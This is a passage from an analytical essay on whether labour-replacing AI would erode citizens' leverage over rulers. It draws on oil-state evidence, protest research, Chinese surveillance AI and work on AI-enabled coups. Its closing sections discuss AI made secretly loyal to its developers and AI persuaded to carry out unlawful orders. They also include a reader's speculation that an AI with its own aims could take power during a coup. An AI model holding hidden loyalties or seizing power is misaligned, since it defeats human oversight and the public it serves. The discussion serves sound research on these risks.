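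Workers' leverage also depends on what kind of work survives. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti starts from Alex Imas's forecast that jobs will move to the "relational sector", where customers want a human being. This sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs, craft brewers and live performers. Borretti accepts that such jobs could keep everyone employed and might be nicer than factory work, but he thinks the people doing them would still be powerless. He argues that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

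He puts this as a condition. A group has power if it can coordinate and if it also has either the means of violence or work that others need:

Power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. Voters in modern democracies seldom threaten violence, but they do the work and can coordinate. Borretti expects AI to take over the work, to make violence hopeless because drones would defeat people armed with rifles, and to make coordination harder because a government could assign a tireless AI analyst to every citizen.

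Nurses are a harder case than podcasters because people can die when nurses strike. But rulers and owners could keep private nurses or machines for themselves, so the strike would mostly hurt other people without power. A strike by childcare workers puts pressure on employers today because parents have to stay at home. If nobody needed the parents' work, their employers would lose nothing. Care workers would therefore lose much of the economic force their strikes have now, but they would keep some moral and electoral influence because the public would notice their absence.

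Even when people prefer a human to do a job, somebody has to pay for it. Most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts this but points out that a state with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and that parents without wages can't pay the fees.

Rich countries moved from factories to services without becoming dictatorships, which seems to count against Borretti's condition. He answers that the remaining physical work is still vital. About 80 per cent of the French economy is services, yet strikes in the other 20 per cent can paralyse the country. He says office workers in effect free-ride on the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. Borretti is uneasy with this answer because it makes his claim hard to falsify. Any democracy's survival could be explained by saying that machines have not yet replaced its last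 few essential workers.

The condition is also too strict. Women, for instance, mostly won the vote through competition between parties. Borretti mentions that priests have held power without fighting or doing this kind of work, but he leaves them aside. His formula works better as a list of what can force concessions from an unwilling ruler. Where rulers already compete for votes or share a religion with their subjects, people can be treated well without either violence or work.

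### Whether owners would still need customers

Even owners who don't need workers might need people to buy their products. Henry Ford is the familiar example of an employer whose high wages let workers buy what the company made. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines when the need for customers would lead owners to fund a basic income or keep AI out of their own companies.

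In his model, people buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method that uses a lot of unskilled labour. One owner per good also has a modern method, which uses less unskilled labour but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers. That staff is worth paying for only if the good has enough customers. Competitors can still use the old method, which keeps the price down to that method's cost, so a modern producer earns the difference between the two methods' costs on each sale.

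AI then replaces all the skilled staff. Each owner saves on salaries, which benefits any company that does it alone. But when every company does it, the middle class that bought the luxuries disappears. Everyone is left with the same income from unskilled work, and goods too far down the list no longer have buyers.

A tax on profits, paid out equally as a basic income, can bring some of these customers back. Suppose, for illustration, that each person earns 12 from unskilled work, and that every good sells for 2 and costs 1 to make by the modern method. Saint-Paul's equations then give the following results.

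| Tax on profits | Basic income per person | Goods each person buys | Owners' combined profit after tax, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The owner of the sixth good wants no tax, because everyone can already afford it. The owner of the eighth wants a tax of 50 per cent. After paying it he keeps 0.5 on each sale, and with a lower tax he would sell nothing.

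The outcome depends on how the owners make decisions. If one owner has the deciding say, he allows AI and sets the lowest tax that lets people afford his product, provided the state can collect that much. If the state could tax profits at no more than 40 per cent, people would run out of money before they could buy the eighth good. Its owner would then prefer to block AI if he was making a profit before, because the skilled workers whom AI would replace are his customers. Saint-Paul proves that a strong enough tax system makes AI with a basic income the better choice when workers have one of two skill levels. His proof is incomplete for a continuous range of skills, but he searched numerically for exceptions and found none.

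If owners instead compete to buy influence, the policy that maximises their combined profit wins, which in the table is a tax of zero. Producers of necessities gain most from avoiding the tax and outbid the owners who need richer customers, so AI is introduced without a basic income. The result changes if they expect popular pressure to force heavy redistribution once AI is in use. They then pay to block AI, because even the salaries of skilled staff would cost them less than the tax. Owners who value staying in business for its own sake would also bid more to keep AI out.

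The last column of the table shows that basic income brings in more sales, but the owners as a group pay more in tax than they gain. This undermines the common argument that the rich will have to give everyone else money because somebody has to buy their products. The owner of the eighth good benefits only because the other owners pay most of the cost of giving him customers. The self-interested case for basic income therefore works only if one owner, or a minority of owners, can tax the rest.

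The model also stops short of full automation, since AI replaces only skilled staff and everyone can still earn something from unskilled work. This matters because the basic income is paid from profits, profits come from what people spend, and that spending starts with wages. If unskilled work also lost its value, owners would be giving people money and getting only part of it back, so they would do better to keep the goods.

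Carvalho describes how they might do that. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With good enough AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that run the house and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would then not need customers. Very few families could make everything they wanted, including computer chips, but they could trade with one another. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the automated production, exchange goods with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

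If Carvalho is right, Saint-Paul's remedy becomes less attractive to owners and harder to carry out. The family with the car factory pays corporate tax, income tax, payroll tax and consumption tax. Once the family's robots produce what it needs at home, it has no transactions to tax. A government could tax the land and the robots instead, since neither is easy to hide, but it would need the power to collect these taxes from people who own a great many robots.

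### What the vote would still be worth

In a democracy, voters who had lost all their labour leverage might still be able to elect a government that taxed capital and shared out the proceeds without the owners' agreement. Saint-Paul assumes that owners hold power, but notes that a worker with the deciding vote would always choose some redistribution.

A reader replying to *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that nobody has to rely on the kindness of companies, because states collect taxes by threatening force. On this view, owners are weaker than they seem, because they mostly have legal title, which is worth something only while the police and courts enforce it. The reader adds that AI could strengthen formal power, so that an army that nominally serves the voters actually serves them. People in a chain of command have their own opinions and interests, but a machine that works as intended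 does what it is told.

Reliable obedience is the best reason for optimism, but it helps whoever gives the orders. A general can endanger voters by refusing to recognise an elected government, or protect them by refusing to help a president cancel an election. Machines that always obeyed the president would remove both the danger and the protection. Voters would be safer only if the machines also refused unlawful orders and the president could not change what counted as unlawful.

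Democracies might also carry on out of habit. Borretti thinks habit would be the most likely explanation if people kept their rights after powerful AI arrived. He points out that retired people have more political power than anyone else in the West, and thinks workers and soldiers accept this because they prefer order to upheaval. Pensioners do well without labour leverage, but they live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Under full automation, no large group of workers would remain to protect other people's claims for the sake of their own future.

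The same reader gives monarchy as another example. Millions of subjects never had a physical reason to obey one man, yet monarchies lasted for centuries, partly because each subject expected the others to obey. Overthrowing a king therefore required many people to change their minds at about the same time. This inertia protects whoever is already in charge. It protects elections only while cancelling one also requires many people to cooperate, and an automated state would need far fewer of them.

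Drago and Laine expect dictatorships with labour-replacing AI to neglect their people. A frightened regime might offer welfare, but it could return to repression later, and AI would help it detect threats early. They think avoiding this outcome probably requires democracy, which would be very hard to build afterwards. Oil has already given some governments an income that depends on few of their citizens, so the history of those countries offers a partial test.

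## Evidence from states that live on oil and other rents

A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. According to the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi, only a few people in such a state generate the income, while the majority just distribute or spend it (Ross, 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). At times, oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several neighbouring states. Their rulers come closer than any others today to not needing their people's work.

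### What oil money lets a ruler do

Suppose someone finds oil in the invented economy before automation, and foreign buyers pay the state 75 units a year for it. The state's revenue rises from 25 units to 100. If workers move a third of their wages off the books, the state still loses 5 units, but that is now 5 per cent of its revenue instead of 20. The ruler could stop taxing wages and still have 85 units.

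A ruler who doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain over them, and people who pay none may have less reason to demand a say in government. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. But he also cites John Waterbury, who sees little evidence that taxes have led to democracy in the Middle East, where heavy taxes have provoked revolts but not pressure for representation.

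Governments can also use oil money to buy off opponents or repress them. Case studies of Saudi Arabia describe spending programmes that reduced the pressure for democracy. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s let the government build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard. Some governments have used their oil wealth to stop independent groups from forming, which makes a revolt harder to organise.

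These two mechanisms have different implications for automation. If taxation matters more, citizens might still make demands on a government that kept taxing them. If the money itself matters more, a ruler with enough AI revenue could buy off or repress opponents whether or not they paid tax.

Ross considers a third explanation that is closer to labour leverage. Countries usually grow rich by educating people and moving them into specialised jobs, and workers with specialised skills can bargain with elites. Oil can make a country rich without these changes.

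### Whether oil helps dictators stay in power

Ross's statistical analysis covers 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It relates each country's score on a 0–10 democracy scale to its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. It controls for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was. An increase of one standard deviation in this oil measure was associated with a score 0.49 points lower five years later. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points.

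Exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. The theory predicts this, because mining needs far fewer workers than farming. But governments also capture much less of the income from farming, so the contrast does not prove that the number of workers is the cause.

A more serious problem is that oil states differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure. Saudi Arabia might well have been an absolute monarchy without oil. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used them.

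In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. They reasoned that if oil hinders democracy, Venezuela should have been less democratic when it depended more on oil. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, greater reliance went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main statistical model, which covers 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

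Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a country's own history cannot show how it would have developed without oil. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised much more.

Andersen and Ross also argue that oil could do little for rulers until they received the money from it. Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled most of the industry outside the West and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the oilfields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

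The change shows up in how often countries became democracies. The table gives the yearly chance of a democratic transition, with countries grouped by the value of the oil and gas they produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 | $100 or more | Under $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

A constant annual chance of 3.70 per cent would compound to about 53 per cent over twenty years, and one of 1.56 per cent to about 27 per cent. Oil states missed much of the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s.

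The result holds with country fixed effects, but its size depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. With a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by about one point over five years. With a break in 1984, the fall is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove the nationalisations were responsible. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, so governments were receiving a larger share of much higher oil revenues.

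Still, their explanation accounts for both sets of results, and later work mostly supports a version of it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, more cautiously suggest that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada, for instance, industrialised partly on resource revenue and remained democratic.

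Oil revenue therefore probably helps dictators stay in power. The evidence that it destroys existing democracies is much weaker, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on them. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that are already democratic when AI revenue arrives.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

Comparisons between countries show little about why oil has this effect. Ross added possible explanations to his model to see how much of oil's effect each accounted for. Taxes accounted for 17 per cent, government consumption for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. Taxes also stopped predicting democracy when he measured them two or three years before democracy instead of one.

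Experiments can test more directly whether paying tax changes how people behave. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports one with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. People in the tax group were about five percentage points more likely to want to monitor the budget. They were also about six points more likely to use a postcard to tell the incumbent they were dissatisfied, though they were no more likely to send a postcard at all.

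Paler also told some participants how the government had spent its money. Among them, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group. People who pay no tax may therefore be less inclined to look for waste, but no more willing to tolerate it once they are told about it. If so, auditors and journalists could partly make up for the lack of taxation, provided the government lets them work. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Loomas and colleagues reran Paler's analysis in 2022 and reproduced seven of its eight claims.

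A larger experiment used a real tax. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. Weigel reports in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) that 11.6 per cent of owners paid in the chosen neighbourhoods, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere.

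Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This was a 31 per cent increase, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The effect was still present, on average, eight months after the tax collectors had come.

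People who paid the tax were no more likely to participate than people who did not. Participation was higher among people who were on the tax register but had not paid. At the meetings, many residents said they would pay if the government provided better services. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, though the campaign also seems to have persuaded people that the government was more capable than they had thought. If bargaining is the main reason, people would lose some of this voice once the state no longer needed their money.

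The experiment measured what people demanded from the government, not whether they got it. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, also points out that most residents were facing a formal tax demand for the first time. They might react less once they were used to it.

Resource windfalls do not always replace taxation, which complicates the theory. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them resource revenue. The districts that received it spent more but did not lower local taxes. A national ruler, however, presumably has more freedom to cut taxes than a district government.

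Alvarado and colleagues (2024) suggest that people's sense of owning public money may matter more than its source. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, they kept the size of the budget the same but varied where the revenue came from and how far people were encouraged to see it as theirs. It was easier to give people a sense of ownership over taxes than over mining fees, but many were barely aware of the taxes they paid, which weakened that feeling. A government that wanted citizens to watch over its AI revenue could tell them the money was theirs, but the Peruvian results suggest that taxing them visibly would work better.

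### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

Norway found a large oilfield in 1969. By then its constitution was more than 150 years old, universal suffrage dated from 1913, and the country had strong unions, competing parties and an established civil service. Equatorial Guinea became independent only in 1968 and immediately fell under a dictatorship. When large-scale oil production began there in the 1990s, Teodoro Obiang had been in power since a coup in 1979. Norway's voters could decide what to do with the oil money, and their governments saved much of it in a public fund. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang and his family controlled the money, and most people saw little benefit.

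Two countries are too few to establish that institutions should be in place before the money arrives, though the contrast between them suggests it. They also differed in other ways. Norway was already much richer, and Ross's model implies that oil does less harm in richer countries. Under the model, a country of twenty million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year drops 0.93 points on the 0–10 democracy scale if its average income was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

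Norway also continued to need its people's work. Its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Norwegians kept working in the rest of the economy and paying high taxes, and they could still strike. So although Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, it is poor evidence that one can survive when its government no longer depends on its citizens.

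Oil revenue arguably financed Venezuela's democracy for decades, but that democracy later collapsed. Having elections before such revenue becomes overwhelming may improve a country's chances of staying democratic, but it doesn't guarantee that the country will.

### How AI differs from oil

Oil states depend on foreigners to buy their oil. When prices fall, their rulers may have to raise money from citizens or give them less. Ross cites a study of Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad. Both sources shrank in the 1980s, and demands for political representation grew. A country whose machines produced most of what its rulers wanted would depend less on foreign buyers and might never have such a crisis.

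Oil production also needs some skilled workers. Iran was a rentier state under the Shah, who spent much of the oil revenue on his armed forces. In late 1978, strikes by oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, which helped bring him down within months. A few tens of thousands of workers had leverage over the state because nobody else could do their jobs, and full automation would remove the need for even this group.

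Oil pays for a government without replacing the teachers, farmers and drivers in the rest of the economy. AI might pay for the government and replace those workers too, which would leave citizens weaker than oil does. Evidence from oil states may therefore understate the danger to people who have lost their labour leverage.

The analogy can also make things look worse than they are. In *Position*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare an automated economy to rentier states and write that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil revenue to pay for public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. The Gulf monarchies are evidence that people can be fairly comfortable while having almost no say in how their country is run.

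Perhaps the most important difference is who receives the income. An oilfield lies inside a country's borders, so its government can seize it, as many did in the 1970s. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can shift their profits to countries with low taxes by moving ownership of their software there. And most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. A government elsewhere might lose the taxes its workers used to pay without gaining any AI revenue to replace them.

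Such a government would have less money to buy off or repress its people. It would resemble oil producers before nationalisation, when foreign companies kept most of the profits and oil had no clear effect on democracy. But those countries still depended on their people's work for most of what they produced. A state with neither useful workers nor AI revenue might be too poor to repress its people effectively or to support them.

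Rentier rulers still rely on people to enforce their orders. The Shah had one of the best-equipped armies in the region, but in February 1979 its commanders declared it neutral, and his government fell the same day.

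## Soldiers, police and officials: the other people rulers depend on

Like the Shah, every ruler depends on soldiers, police, tax inspectors, clerks and others who carry out their orders. These people can refuse an order, delay it, leak it to the people it threatens, or mutiny. This power is separate from labour leverage. Riot police add little to a country's output, but a ruler with a crowd outside the palace may fall if the police stay at home.

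Suppose a crackdown needs 20 commanders, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is about 36 per cent. If machines that always obeyed replaced 15 of the commanders, the chance would rise to 77 per cent.

Commanders watch one another because an officer who is alone in refusing an order may face a firing squad, while one who obeys when the others refuse may later stand trial for murder. Naunihal Singh's 2014 book on military coups, *Seizing Power*, argues that soldiers mostly try to join whichever side they expect other soldiers to join. An army can therefore appear loyal until the day it changes sides, which may surprise even the ruler.

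### Two orders that failed

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that scholars of protest often cite Serbia in 2000, when the security forces changed loyalty. Slobodan Milošević had refused to concede an election that September. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike, and the police who came to break the strike gave way when thousands of supporters arrived. Zoran Đinđić, an opposition leader, secretly met the commander of a feared special police unit, who promised that his men would hold back. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Chenoweth (2020) recounts in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that security forces refused orders to shoot at the demonstrators. Milošević gave up the next day. The miners' labour leverage had made the crisis urgent, and the refusals by police and security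 forces stopped him from ending it by force.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, failed in a similar way after he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to cancel his decree. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have lawmakers dragged out of the chamber, and that he had not done so. A senior intelligence official told parliament that Yoon had asked him to help arrest politicians. The soldiers moved slowly, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, which lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. It said the lawmakers had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

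### What the record of uprisings shows

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted such cases in their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. The updated data cover 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. The table shows the outcomes of the 565 campaigns that had ended.

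| Outcome | Mostly nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed movements attract more people from more parts of society. More soldiers, officials and business owners then have reasons to stop cooperating with the regime.

The comparison with armed campaigns is now in serious doubt. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book's evidence and found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. Other results changed when they made modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistical model. They conclude only that the data fail to show a large general advantage for nonviolence, not that it backfires.

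The argument about rulers' dependence rests on a different claim, that refusals by the security forces decide outcomes. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases. Marianne Dahl of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says that many protests succeed because the military changes sides, as in Romania and East Germany in 1989 and in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. She adds that researchers do not know why soldiers do this.

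How rulers recruit may affect whether their forces stay loyal. According to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, some scholars think Egypt's and Tunisia's armies resisted a brutal crackdown because they were relatively professional. Syria's security services, which were largely clan-based, fought for the regime. A dictator who fills his guard with relatives is trying to get the reliability that obedient machines would offer, but the size of his family limits how many guards he can recruit this way.

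Refusals may also be a symptom of a regime that is already failing. Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups* (2026) points out that Eduard Shevardnadze, the Georgian president whom protesters drove out in 2003, could not pay his police. If so, counting defections overstates the power of crowds.

Uprisings have also become less successful. In Chenoweth's data, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but has been below 34 per cent since 2010. Armed campaigns have done even worse, at 8 per cent. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements, which have become smaller and have relied on demonstrations while neglecting general strikes. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010.

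Gleditsch, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied the same decline over a longer period in *Only a moment in time?*. They estimated how much mass mobilisation raised an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy between 1900 and 2019, allowing the effect to change over time. They found a clear effect only from the early 1980s until about the Arab Spring of 2011. Before 1980, protests made rulers more likely to fall, but democracy did not usually follow. In Ethiopia, for instance, the protests and strikes of 1974 helped to replace an emperor with a military dictatorship. After 2011, protests no longer made regimes more likely to fall. They also found signs that rulers have become less sensitive to defections among the elite.

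Two members of the team, Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, report in *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday* that neither trends in the size of campaigns nor trends in state repression match the rise and fall in campaigns' success. The mismatch with size counts against part of Chenoweth's explanation. But these measures are crude, and they would miss "smart repression", in which a government uses new technology to identify and quietly pressure the people who matter most. Rudolfsen and Dahl also list victories since 2019, including those in Bangladesh and South Korea, so the decline may not last.

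Even with lower odds of success, refusing to cooperate may still be what makes other protections work. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* (2026) reports research on thousands of groups whose compliance keeps rulers in power, such as businesses, unions, churches and security forces. Opponents who relied only on litigation, legislation and voting had about a 7.5 per cent chance of stopping a slide away from democracy. When they also used broad civil resistance, the chance was around 53 per cent. Some of this gap probably arises because broad movements form where the opposition is already strong. Still, the figures make it hard to be confident that courts and elections could stop such a slide alone.

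### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on smart repression comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local governments bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and whether the systems worked. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies by the police and other security agencies.

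About 18 more incidents of unrest in a prefecture (one standard deviation) were followed by roughly 0.7 more purchase contracts in the next quarter (about 0.20 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest.

A local boom or slump might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably not what the police buy. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

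It was harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police buy them where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured it. One standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, accumulated over earlier quarters, cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference.

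The first of these estimates is only just statistically significant, and the places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways. But AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the results are less likely to reflect only that some local governments were well run or keen on technology.

Police departments that bought the systems also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The systems were already replacing, on a small scale, some of the people who might one day refuse an order.

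The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

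These systems are now old. In a working paper on exports, also from 2023, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they faced domestic unrest. In China, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in several cities in November 2022 despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. A system that identifies people one at a time may deter a small protest better than a sudden, widespread one.

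### Mass armies and what soldiers got in return

Rulers have also needed many soldiers to fight other states, which gave ordinary men a further claim on their rulers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) traced the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them. Late in the twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

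Scheve and Stasavage also studied inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. In their 2012 paper, they found very strong evidence that mobilising for mass warfare led to heavy taxes on inherited wealth, but little evidence that extending the vote did. They think a government that sends poor men to fight has trouble defending low taxes on the rich who stay at home. The finding about the vote is a problem for the theory that elites gave people the vote as a lasting promise of redistribution, because the vote alone does not seem to have brought about this form of it.

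The end of mass conscription offers a partial test of what happens when rulers stop needing people. The United States stopped conscripting men in 1973 and France in 2001. Neither country then took away men's right to vote, which is mildly reassuring. But these men still worked and paid taxes, so they lost only one of their sources of leverage over the government. Volunteer armies also still depend on human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

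### How AI could remove the check

An army of machines might not refuse orders. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become easier. A head of government or a general could replace staff with personally loyal AI systems. The people who build AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and it would stay loyal to them after the army or the civil service had adopted it. A few officials or executives could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

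AI could reduce the number of people who have to agree to a leader's plans. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who needs that many people has to persuade them that the project is acceptable, or at least hide its purpose from them. With AI workers, he could do without most of them.

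The danger could arise well before full automation. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A president with a modest number of loyal machines might do the same, especially if human soldiers expected the machines to win.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, partly for reasons that have little to do with manpower. Most officers believe in civilian rule and expect their colleagues to do the same. No country has tried doing without officers, so it is unclear how much protection against coups would remain without them.

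### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, who co-wrote the work on coups, thinks power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she describes three pathways. The first is the deliberate seizure of power. In the second, economic forces make a few companies or states so rich that they can bypass everyone else, while most people lose their labour leverage. The third concerns what she calls epistemics, people's ability to understand what is going on and act on it. People might come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, or events might move too fast to follow.

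She expects the three to reinforce one another, because seizing power is easier when people lack the leverage to resist or don't understand the situation well enough to try.

Qureshi objects that nobody in a country like the United States would accept losing the right to vote, which took generations to win. Hadshar agrees, and imagines that elections continue. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

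This would make the check that worked in Belgrade and Seoul ineffective. A policeman who is ordered to shoot can recognise the order as wrong and refuse. In Hadshar's story nobody gives such an order. One official helps to automate the selection of candidates and another buys the software, and both are doing routine work.

The story is speculative, and Hadshar says it would be far more extreme than anything in history. She also said she would not be very worried about it if AI stayed at its December 2025 level, but AI has advanced since then. The least plausible part is perhaps that voters stay content. People who depend on handouts have good reason to pay attention to who controls those handouts, and a rival politician could win votes by promising to break up the arrangement. Hadshar would presumably answer that the same AI systems shape what voters hear about that politician.

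### Human command, lawful machines and rival groups

Protection against a coup comes from the number of people who can refuse orders and from how differently they think. Armed forces say they will keep people in command, but that could mean very few people. A US Defense Department directive of 2023, for instance, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A single general who approves the targets of 10,000 drones satisfies a rule of this kind, even though he may be planning a coup himself. A rival's faster, more automated army would also put pressure on a government to reduce the number of people who can refuse.

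AI systems could instead learn to refuse unlawful orders. In some ways they would be better at it than soldiers, because they have no families to threaten and no pensions to lose. The trouble is that copies of one system will probably all make the same decision. If somebody with access to the system retrains it, or convinces it that the order is legal, no awkward minority of soldiers remains to drag its feet. The law may also be unclear on the night. Yoon presented his decree as an exercise of his constitutional powers, and the court took four months to rule that he had broken the law. (What it would take to build AI that obeys the law, and who would interpret the law for it, matters just as much for courts.)

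Rival groups will have AI too. Hadshar thinks it could help large numbers of people coordinate much faster, which might make majorities more powerful than ever. Harvard's Ash Center has published a report, *AI for Democracy Movements*, on how the technology could help democracy campaigners. Hadshar accepts that plotters could use the same tools. Better coordination also mostly produces larger crowds, which have often won by changing the minds of the people sent to stop them but would have to win in some other way against machines.

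Attempts to protect one institution can also weaken another. Hadshar's example is audits that search AI systems for secret loyalties. These audits would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but would also prevent a well-meaning company from building in a way to switch its systems off if a government used them to seize power.

80,000 Hours thinks power might stay dispersed anyway. Competition could keep any one developer from getting far ahead, and most people who are powerful today would lose out if a small group took control, so they have good reason to resist. This is probably the most convincing reply because it relies on self-interest, but it works only while those people can see what is happening and still have some means to stop it.

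Would-be dictators might also fear their own AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it completely, because he could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to take power for itself, and the new ruler would already have dismissed the soldiers who might have protected him.

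## Whether rulers keep their own place

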